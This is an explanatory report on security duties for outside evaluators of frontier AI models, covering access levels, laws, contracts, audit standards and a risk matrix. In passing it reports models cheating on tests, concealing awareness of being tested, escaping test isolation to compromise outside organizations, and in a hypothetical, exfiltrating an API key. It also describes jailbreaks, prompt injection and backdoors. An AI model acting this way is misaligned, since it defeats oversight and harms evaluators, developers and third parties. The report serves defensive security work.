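# Information security requirements for third-party AI evaluators

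## What outside evaluators do and what they hold

Third-party AI evaluators are organizations that test AI models, or the safety practices around them, from outside the company that built the model. Developers, the companies that build the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta), run extensive tests of their own. They also give evaluators access, often before a model's release and sometimes with its safety filters switched off. Evaluators therefore hold both a means of access to the model and records of what it did during testing. Criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services have reasons to want both. Security requirements for evaluators are the laws, contract terms and technical measures that keep the access, the records and the tested models under control.

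*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes four common kinds of test. Evaluators check whether a model could help to build a weapon or automate a cyberattack, whether it tends to deceive or sabotage, whether they can break its safeguards, and how much it helps a person with bad intentions to carry out a harmful task.

### Who the evaluators are

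METR, a research nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. Transluce, another nonprofit, agreed in November 2026 to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior. Irregular, a security company, concentrates on models' hacking skills, and Goodfire, also a company, makes tools for studying what happens inside a model. Among government evaluators, Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with developers.

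In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI states that it offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline on principle, and that no payment depends on the result. Transluce declines a fee for its review, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. A government institute can use the state's security staff and existing procedures for handling secrets, while a nonprofit has to build or buy the equivalent.

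OpenAI gives two main reasons for giving outside evaluators access: they guard against a company's tendency to confirm its own beliefs, and their findings give the public better grounds for trust. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that feedback from evaluators' attacks helps developers repair weak safeguards, and that a state body can bring national security knowledge that companies lack. It also warns that the science is too young for an evaluator to certify a model as safe.

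Outside evaluators have often had limited access to models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a single week. Developers have since given outsiders more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In November, OpenAI named four evaluators whose staff will work inside the company in what it calls embedded assessments.

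### Three levels of access

With black-box access, an evaluator can send requests to a model and read its replies but can't see its internals. This is enough for METR's time-horizon test, which gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person would take, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust. In one task, the model cheated by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Evaluators need a detailed record of each run to identify and assess cases like this, which is one reason they store so much sensitive text.

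Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, or some influence over them. The evaluator might see the model's probability for each possible next word, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the evaluator chooses. In an experiment that fits this middle level, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of a model called o3. When they removed passages in which it speculated that it was in a test, the rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages instead, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out that nobody can edit a model's reasoning through ordinary black-box access.

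With white-box access, an evaluator can read and alter the model's activations, which are the numbers passing through the network as it runs. The fullest version also lets the evaluator inspect the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer. One white-box method searches the activations for signs that a model has recognized that it is being tested but hasn't said so. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic did this with its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken recognition at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for recognition that the model put into words, so a black-box evaluator would have missed most of it.

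Definitions of the access levels vary. Charnock and colleagues count a model's raw reasoning as black-box material, while Hurel and colleagues, who borrow the same three levels, count it as grey-box. An agreement to provide "grey-box access" therefore leaves much unspecified, and both sides do better to list the items it covers.

Deeper access allows better tests but gives a thief more to steal, and even access that looks harmless can lead to something worse. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* assumes that developers will not expose a model's internals at all, for fear of losing trade secrets. By late 2026 that assumption was too strong. Goodfire's researchers will analyze the internals of OpenAI's models, though they will do so within OpenAI, according to the company announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

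### Access without the weights

Most evaluators never hold the model's weights. They use an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another over a network. The model runs on the developer's servers, and the evaluator receives only its replies. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that shows the sender has permission. Charnock and colleagues point out that an API can even support some grey-box and white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. METR used an API to access the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning.

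An attacker who copied everything on an evaluator's systems would normally get keys and files. The developer could cancel the keys, but it could not recall model weights once they were copied. In 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, including the weights. The complete model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network, and Meta had no way to get the copies back.

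An API still doesn't fully protect a model. With enough queries, an attacker can train an imitation on the model's answers. This technique is called distillation, and Hurel and colleagues count it as a form of model theft.

### Reduced safeguards and the stolen key

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that screen inputs and outputs. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a power station, an evaluator cannot tell whether it is able to. Developers therefore give some evaluators access with reduced safeguards, either by switching off the filters or by providing a "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI defines as one that answers any request, even a harmful one. Evaluators of biological and cyber risk have tested OpenAI's models both with and without the usual safeguards. The AI Security Institute regards such access as essential for finding out what a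 model can do.

Access to a model with reduced safeguards also makes a stolen key more dangerous. A thief with a key to a public model gets what any paying customer can have, at somebody else's expense, as happened to METR in March 2026. A key to a model with reduced safeguards gives the thief a model that will help with a cyberattack, and possibly one more capable than anything on the market. Charnock and colleagues raise this danger in connection with a malicious evaluator who misuses a helpful-only model, but a thief could misuse it in the same way. With a public model, the developer's filters still help prevent serious harm after a key is stolen. Without those filters, much of the responsibility for preventing that harm falls on the evaluator's own security.

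Some confidentiality arrangements may make it harder for a developer to tell a thief from an evaluator. Evaluators want to keep their test questions from developers, so the AI Security Institute asks for guarantees that the developer will not log its requests, and OpenAI has agreed to retain no data when a test requires it. Without a record of the requests, the developer has less evidence to go on, especially since evaluators normally ask large numbers of dangerous questions.

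### What sits on an evaluator's systems

METR (2026), in an account of two security incidents, sorted its holdings into four categories, from least to most sensitive.

| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Results and transcripts that METR has made public | None listed |
| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results that involve only public models and information; outputs of public models | API keys for public models |
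| 3. Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or any that include hidden reasoning | API keys for hidden reasoning, non-public models or models without production safeguards |
| 4. Highly sensitive information | Model architecture, training processes, release dates, internal incidents and other business secrets | None listed |

METR puts the third and fourth categories behind information barriers, which are rules and technical blocks that keep material from staff who do not need it. Researchers who handle only the first two categories work with less friction. METR calls the scheme simplified. A public model stays in category 2 if the only change is that the developer has agreed to retain no data, but it moves to category 3 once somebody disables its safeguards. How carefully an evaluator must guard a key therefore depends more on the settings behind it than on the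 model's name.

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers often show users only a summary of it. Evaluators ask for the raw text of this hidden reasoning because it can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. A competitor would also want the text, to train a model that imitates the original.

Facts about the work can be as sensitive as the files. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR allows only the researchers on a project to know a non-public model's capabilities, the evaluation timetable and even which developer is involved. It also warns staff not to confirm that they lack access to a model, since a few such denials would let a listener work out which one they do have.

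METR's table does not list knowledge of how to do harm separately. An evaluator that spends weeks breaking a model's safeguards ends up with working methods for doing so and the dangerous answers they produced. The AI Security Institute counts such information among the most sensitive it handles, and adds that an evaluator's work may produce a system more dangerous than the one the developer supplied. Fine-tuning on harmful data is an obvious way this could happen.

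Evaluators also work with several developers at once. Within the same few weeks in early 2026, four competing companies gave METR access to their best internal models and non-public information. A nonprofit in that position could be an easier target for an attacker than four large companies that each have a security department.

### Three sources of harm

Hurel and colleagues distinguish between deliberate attacks, accidents and misbehavior by the model itself. The attacker may be a criminal group, a rival company or a state, and is usually an outsider, though their definition also covers an employee who abuses access. Accidents can expose data without an attacker. In one of METR's incidents, sensitive transcripts ended up in a database meant only for material from public models, and a flaw made them accessible to outsiders. METR believes that no attacker read them.

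The third source is specific to AI evaluation, because the model being tested can act. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI reports that its models, running with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity tests, got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its test runs and found three in which a model had reached a real organization, according to ID Tech Wire's *AI Update* (2026). The instructions for those models wrongly stated that they had no internet access, so human error and model behavior both played a part. In a first search of its own evaluations, METR found no evidence of a model hacking anyone outside.

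An evaluator has to prepare for outside intruders, for a model that gets out of its test environment, and for mistakes such as saving a transcript in the wrong place. Protection against one of these may do little against the others. Strong passwords, for example, do little against a model that is already inside the evaluator's network. The evaluator needs to know which laws, codes and contract terms bind it, which controls suit the access it has, and how a small staff can build them. It also needs to know how to keep a capable model inside the test environment and what to do in the first hours after a breach. Other questions are whether the work would be safer on the developer's premises, and whether the findings could still reach the public. It also matters whether evaluators guard this material less well than the developers who lend it to them, and whether a small organization could keep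 out a determined intelligence service.

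## Finding out which requirements apply

Few of an evaluator's security duties come from laws about AI. Those laws mostly regulate the developer, who passes some of its obligations on to the evaluator by contract. Codes of practice and voluntary standards influence the contract's terms, but they rarely bind an evaluator that has not agreed to them. An evaluator therefore has to read the contract to learn its own duties, as well as the laws and codes to understand what its client must do.

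Laws on trade secrets, personal data and unauthorized access to computers also apply to evaluators, as they do to any other organization.

### Laws on frontier AI

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. These companies must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that these duties fall on the provider. Article 55 gives an outside evaluator no security duty of its own. If someone stole an evaluator's key to a pre-release model, European officials would probably question the provider first.

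The Act presumes systemic risk once a model's training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, but they also warn that the threshold may soon cover hundreds of models, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and recall them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

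Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the US federal government has left the large developers to regulate themselves. The statutory duties come from the states.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they secure unreleased model weights. The law doesn't require developers to hire an evaluator, and it sets no requirements for the evaluators they do hire, whether on confidentiality, security or licensing.

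New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This law, too, regulates developers and sets no security or confidentiality rules for evaluators. The reporting deadline could still affect evaluators, because developers will want to hear from them about an incident well before the 72 hours are up.

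Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors will see some of a developer's confidential records, so organizations that want this work should check the statute's conditions for auditors and expect to settle the remaining security terms by contract.

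An evaluator can often learn from a client's published framework which of these rules the client is trying to meet. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a similar template that draws mainly on the EU's code and secondarily on SB 53, and it includes a section on independent external assessors.

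### Codes of practice and public pledges

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the broad duties of Article 55 into specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, and developers that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission, the safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

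The provisions on evaluators are in Appendices 3.4 and 3.5. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has summarized them. Developers that sign must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model has already proved comparably safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The evaluators need relevant expertise and must "follow strict security and confidentiality protocols". In return, the developer gives them adequate access, which can include a model's activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

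The Code sets no measurable level for the evaluator's security. It uses the word "appropriate", and the Institute uses "strict", but neither word specifies what certificate an evaluator should hold, what class of attacker it should withstand or what test it should pass. A government institute and a five-person nonprofit could both claim to have appropriate protocols, and the developer would have to decide whether to believe them. The Code's more detailed security measures, in Commitment 6 and Appendix 4, were written for developers protecting their own models, though an evaluator could borrow from them.

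The Code is a little more specific about how much access evaluators should get. Charnock and colleagues note that "appropriate" access can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They match these to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, with more information about the model at each step. The Code has no equivalent scale for evaluators' security.

The Code's conditions on evaluators apply to the full assessment that a developer must carry out at least before it puts a model on the market. Developers also run "lighter-touch" evaluations at chosen points during development, for example after a certain amount of training, and these need not follow Appendix 3. An outside firm that ran such a check on a partly trained model could be handling material as secret as the finished model, and the Code would set no conditions on how it did so.

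Under clause 2.7 of the UK government's voluntary *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a developer that works with an external provider "shall undertake a due diligence assessment" and "should ensure" that the provider follows the code. "Shall" makes the assessment a firmer requirement than ensuring compliance. It isn't clear that an evaluator counts as an external provider, since the term more naturally describes a supplier of software or data. A cautious evaluator would assume that it does and prepare for the developer's assessment.

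The newest commitments come from the White House. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball calls the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and reports that it centers on independent audits and internal controls. It is "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

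The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Their dates for control standards fall in January, so the auditors may be hired before the standards are in place. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls the arrangement a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a stricter scheme, but the question is fair because the pledge has only moral force.

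### What the contracts contain

For most evaluators, the contract matters more than any law or code, but it is also the hardest to study. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that developers typically grant access to non-public information through custom contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees.

In November 2025, OpenAI released excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators, who sign non-disclosure agreements. Under these terms, an evaluator must hold confidential information "in strict confidence", use it only for the work, and take "all actions reasonably necessary" to protect it, including procedures "to minimize the possibility of unauthorized use or disclosure".

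The definition of confidential information covers what the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. Because the terms are confidential, evaluators cannot freely compare the security conditions they have accepted, which helps explain why so little about them is public.

Outputs from non-public models are confidential too. OpenAI's definition of a non-public model includes "versions and snapshots" that the general public doesn't have at the time of the proposed publication. An evaluator that tested an early checkpoint may therefore have to keep protecting the outputs after the finished model is released. The same probably applies to a version without safeguards, which the public may never get.

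In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. The exception may matter more than the limit, since a developer could treat its training methods as trade secrets for many years. Under the same excerpt, if a court orders disclosure, the evaluator must try to limit it, seek confidential treatment and let the developer take part in the proceedings. This excerpt refers to a "Receiving Party", while some others call the evaluator the "Supplier", so the excerpts probably come from more than one agreement, and an evaluator's own contract may not contain the two-year limit.

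The excerpts don't mention a deadline for reporting a breach, a duty to delete data when the work ends, a specific security standard or a security review before access begins. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so the full agreements may cover all of these.

**Example: a key misused over a weekend**

An evaluator might notice on a Friday evening that someone has used one of its keys from an unfamiliar address. The published wording requires it to take all actions reasonably necessary to protect confidentiality, which surely includes telling OpenAI. But it's unclear from the wording whether the evaluator must call within the hour or can investigate first and write on Monday. If the key opened a model with reduced safeguards, waiting could give an intruder the weekend to use it for cyberattacks.

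An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by asking the developer, before accepting a key, to state in writing whom the evaluator must tell about a suspected breach and how quickly, when it must delete transcripts, and what security measures the developer considers reasonable. Agreeing on those measures in advance helps both sides, because after a theft each will have a strong incentive to interpret "reasonably necessary" in its own favor.

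Contracts also limit how long access lasts. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one developer said the longest continuous access it had given an external evaluator before release was more than three weeks, and another said more than two weeks. Embedded work can last longer. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues argue that short engagements make evaluations worse, but a short engagement also limits how long a stolen key is useful, provided someone cancels the key. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues point to other industries, where auditors get temporary accounts that expire automatically.

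An evaluator with several clients has to satisfy several contracts. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could unintentionally carry knowledge from one developer to another, and encryption and access controls can't remove what a researcher remembers. A small evaluator may find it simplest to apply its strictest client's terms to all clients' material, though it will then pay for protection that some clients didn't ask for.

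### Conditions that developers publish

A company can refuse access to evaluators who don't meet the security requirements it sets out in a blog post, and it can write those requirements into the next contract, even though the post itself isn't binding on evaluators.

OpenAI added to its public conditions for evaluators during 2026. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which it published in May, covers how to design tests and report results. The playbook advises evaluators on how to get the best performance out of a model and how to check whether the model cheated, but it sets no security duties for them. Its recommendations on what to report make an exception for security and confidentiality concerns.

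Then, in late July, OpenAI's models went beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular. In response, OpenAI (2026) promised to review its approach to third-party testing, including how it identifies higher-risk evaluations and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also promised to set expectations for isolation, credential handling, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test, and to establish clearer procedures for reporting incidents. This list covers most of what one would expect in a security standard for evaluators. OpenAI still had to work on these subjects in August 2026, after years of outside testing, which suggests that its earlier expectations were incomplete or at least unclear.

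In a post on models with critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI also promised to give its testing partners "recommended security controls" for higher-risk work. These controls are optional unless the contract requires them. Anthropic also published practices for its test environments in August 2026.

In September, OpenAI released a document setting out what it wants from outside assessors more generally. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it contains four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. In the first area, assessors would examine safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity. They would check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff met the conditions each case depends on. In the second, they would use grey-box access to test whether safeguards withstand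 attempts to break them. OpenAI also wants authorized tests of how AI agents interact with access controls and sandboxes under realistic conditions.

Work of this kind would give an assessor sensitive knowledge of a developer's weak points, but OpenAI's condition on security is very general. According to 杨's *OpenAI新举措：允许第三方机构在模型训练、开发阶段进行安全评估*, OpenAI wants assessments to have "robust security practices" (translated from the Chinese), strong independence, scientific rigor and clear responsibilities. "Robust" is no easier to measure than "strict" or "appropriate". Lama Ahmad, who wrote OpenAI's document and leads its work with outside experts, was more specific in an interview, saying that the company may bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive assessments.

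OpenAI began embedded assessments in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution. Under this arrangement, the developer takes on much of the security work the evaluator would otherwise do. An evaluator that also runs tests from its own office still has to protect what it keeps there.

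### Voluntary standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, issued a standard called AEF-1 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues describe it as setting "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations and quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This is meant to make the evaluation worth doing, and only a developer can satisfy it, so an evaluator can't cite this requirement as evidence that it keeps keys safe. A common standard can still reduce negotiation, which leaves both sides more time to discuss security.

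A 2025 report on third-party assessments by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, focuses more on evaluators' obligations. It lists "security readiness" among the elements of an effective assessment. Assessors should follow strict data-handling rules, honor confidentiality agreements and control access to sensitive information. They must also "demonstrate their capacity to responsibly handle privileged access before receiving it". This is the clearest public statement in any of these sources that evaluators should be checked before they get access. But the Forum doesn't specify what would count as a demonstration, and it presents the report as a description of its members' practices because no prescribed standards existed.

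The Forum also recommends that developers provide only the minimum information an assessment needs, which varies with the type of work. An evaluator repeating a developer's tests needs the model and the original procedures, while one reviewing the reasoning behind a safety decision may need only documents. Even an evaluator that has no access to the model may still need tight security, because a document that details how a safeguard works can help someone defeat it.

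Brundage and colleagues take a different approach, with a scale for how much an audit can establish. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the contributors. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and corresponds to the best of current practice. The paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a wider look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
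- **AAL-3** would have auditors take still less for granted, but is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would involve continuous verification and would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

These levels indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions, not how secure the auditor's systems are, so experience with AAL-2 work doesn't prove that those systems are safe. Auditors do need stronger security at higher levels, because they have to see more and rely less on the company's summaries.

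The paper relies largely on controlled access to manage this. A developer might show certain material only on its own premises, to part of the audit team, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. An AI system might summarize or analyze material too sensitive to share at all. The paper also calls for credible oversight of auditors. It argues that all this is achievable partly on the grounds that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, who are paid to attack a company's systems. This is a good precedent for sharing documents but a weaker one for sharing a model without safeguards, which could help someone break into a power company if it were stolen.

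### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 attest

A developer that wants a firmer requirement than "appropriate" safeguards can ask for an independent security assessment of the evaluator, usually a SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certification. Both come from general business computing.

SOC 2 is a type of report devised by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An organization describes its systems and controls, and an independent accounting firm examines them against a set of criteria. The security criteria always apply, while those for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, typically between three months and a year, which makes it much better evidence. Even a Type II report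 is an opinion and can list controls that failed, so a developer needs to read it, not just check that it exists.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organization identifies its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and reviews the results regularly. It must also list the controls it has adopted and justify those it has left out. A certification body audits this work, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years and returns each year to check. The certificate is evidence that the organization manages security in an orderly way. The similarly named ISO 42001 covers the management of AI systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to ISO 42001, but that standard is no substitute for ISO 27001 when the concern is theft.

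The main weakness of both schemes is their scope. The organization being audited chooses which systems the auditor examines, so an evaluator might include its email and laptops but leave out the machines it runs models on. Neither has a standard test for whether a capable model can escape a sandbox or how long the evaluator could keep out an intelligence service.

**Example: a good report and a lost key**

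Suppose an evaluator has a Type II report showing no failures on the systems where it stores transcripts. To save time, a researcher copies the developer's key into a test environment that the auditor never examined. The model being tested there finds the key and sends it to an outside server. The developer has lost control of the key, even though everything in the report is still true.

A developer can guard against this by asking which systems the report covers and comparing them with where its keys and data will go. Hurel and colleagues list more specific controls for evaluators, which could fill some of the gaps that a general audit leaves.

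### The sources of duty compared

| Source | Who must comply | Requirement | Check | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Adequate cybersecurity for the model; no separate duty for evaluators | European Commission can request information and access | Enforcement against the developer, including recall of the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | Use evaluators with appropriate security protocols; no measurable level | Developer judges the evaluator; Commission oversees the developer | Evaluator may not qualify for the work; developer may struggle to show that it complies with the Act |
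| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Large developers | Published frameworks and incident reports; annual audits in Illinois from 2028; no security rules for evaluators in California or New York | State authorities; outside auditors in Illinois | Penalties for the developer, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation in New York |
| White House commitments | Six companies that signed | Independent audits and internal controls | Auditors whom the companies hire | Damage to reputation |
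| UK AI cybersecurity code | Organizations that adopt it | Due diligence on external providers, which may include evaluators | Developer's own assessment | No legal penalty under the code |
| Contract, as in OpenAI's excerpts | The evaluator | Strict confidence and all reasonably necessary protection | Not in the published excerpts | Possible loss of access or a claim for breach of contract |
| Developers' published conditions | Evaluators that want access | "Robust" practices; recommended controls for higher-risk tests | Developer's judgment | Refusal or withdrawal of access |
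| AEF-1 | Parties that adopt it | Minimum operating conditions, including enough technical access | Depends on the parties | No legal penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum report | Nobody, unless a contract adopts it | Security readiness, shown before access | Developer's judgment | Developer may refuse access |
| AI Assurance Levels | Nobody, unless a contract adopts them | Secure access that suits the depth of the audit | No established scheme | Less confidence in the audit |
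| SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | Organizations that choose them or accept them by contract | Security controls within a chosen scope | Accounting firm or certification body | Failures in the report, or loss of the certificate |

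## Matching security controls to the access granted

An evaluator that has promised "appropriate" or "robust" security still has to decide which measures to pay for. Hurel and colleagues offer a method for this in a May 2026 paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank. The evaluator and the developer list the types of access the work requires, look up how much each type adds to a set of security risks, and choose controls for the risks that rate highest. The paper's first recommendation is that security concerns should not delay important safety tests, so the method is meant for fitting controls to the access rather than refusing access.

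The method relies on expert judgment. A RUSI taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and the paper draws on discussions with 39 experts. Taskforce members and other specialists then reviewed drafts. RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* page names Google as the sponsor and lists members from Google, Google DeepMind, METR, Irregular and the Frontier Model Forum, among others. The paper doesn't make evaluators solely responsible for any control, even though the taskforce's sponsor is a developer and might prefer to leave that work to evaluators.

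The paper covers only access to closed models by evaluation companies and independent researchers, so a government body such as the AI Security Institute would have to adapt it. It focuses on human attackers and human error, and largely leaves out misbehavior by the model itself. It also predates the incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations during tests, so an evaluator needs other guidance on containing a capable model.

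### The risk categories

Three of the paper's seven risk categories concern what an attacker might take from the model or do to it. Model theft means getting a working copy, by copying the weights or by distillation. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the developer's training methods, data and techniques to build something similar. The paper's example is the case of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing details of the hardware and software behind the company's AI training. Model manipulation means altering the model so it no longer behaves as its developer intended, for instance by training it on poisoned data or planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger for harmful behavior).

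In a safety bypass, the attacker gets around the safeguards without changing the model. The attacker might use a jailbreak, which is a request worded to override the model's safety training, or prompt injection, which hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. The effect of a jailbreak ends with the session, whereas a manipulated model stays altered for everyone who uses it.

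Accidental exposure covers leaks caused by mistakes or weak procedures, with no attacker involved. Credential compromise means an attacker obtains a password, key or access token. In 2025, thieves stole tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. They used the tokens to copy large amounts of data and look for more passwords and keys. Developers place similar trust in evaluators. The last category, access persistence, means an attacker exploits access that still works after the authorized period.

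The paper's matrix has a column rating each of the seven risk categories and an eighth rating weaponization, the use of a model's abilities to cause real harm. The paper treats weaponization as an outcome of these risks.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

A high rating means the type of access is a primary means of attack, and the attack would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access makes the attack noticeably easier but isn't the main means. A low rating means the access contributes indirectly or only to a limited extent. Although these ratings are called severity levels, they don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

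The paper counts six access types in one place and seven in another, but the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation results. Query access includes the model's answers, raw reasoning and word probabilities. Write access to internals includes fine-tuning. Configuration means system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and similar settings. Environment and scaffolding covers the tools and network connections around the model. A dash marks a combination the paper treats as not applicable.

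| Access type | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Bypass | Weaponization | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and inference | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals (read) | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals (write) | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
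| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Environment and scaffolding | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Write access to internals is rated the riskiest, with four high ratings, while no other row has more than two. Someone who can change the weights can remove the safeguards or plant a backdoor. Every type of access carries some risk, since an attacker can use even limited access to explore a system. The paper also concludes that queries and evaluation results carry the lowest risk overall, but the table doesn't clearly support this, because each of those rows has a high rating and the configuration row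 has none.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) states that stolen credentials and unrevoked access make every other risk worse, whatever type of access an evaluator has. It adds that remote testing often requires developers to expose credentials over the internet, and that leaked keys can stay valid for months.

In April 2026, a few members of a private online forum reportedly got into Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day the company announced its limited release. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It located the model partly by using details from a data breach at another company. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's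 AI model Mythos* that the group still had access when the story came out. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that its own systems were affected.

If that account is right, requiring a second proof of identity would probably not have stopped the group, since the contractor's employee could have supplied it. Narrower permissions and closer monitoring would have had a better chance. But monitoring only for dangerous requests would have missed the group, which reportedly avoided hacking tasks so as not to attract attention.

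### How far to trust the ratings

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings in their matrix "merely indicative rather than conclusive", and there are good reasons to treat them that way. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) studied matrices that combine frequency with severity, but two of his criticisms also apply to this one. Different users can interpret the categories differently, and risks of very different sizes can get the same rating. For example, the matrix rates theft as a medium risk both for query access, where the thief would get an imitation, and for write access, where the thief could copy the weights themselves.

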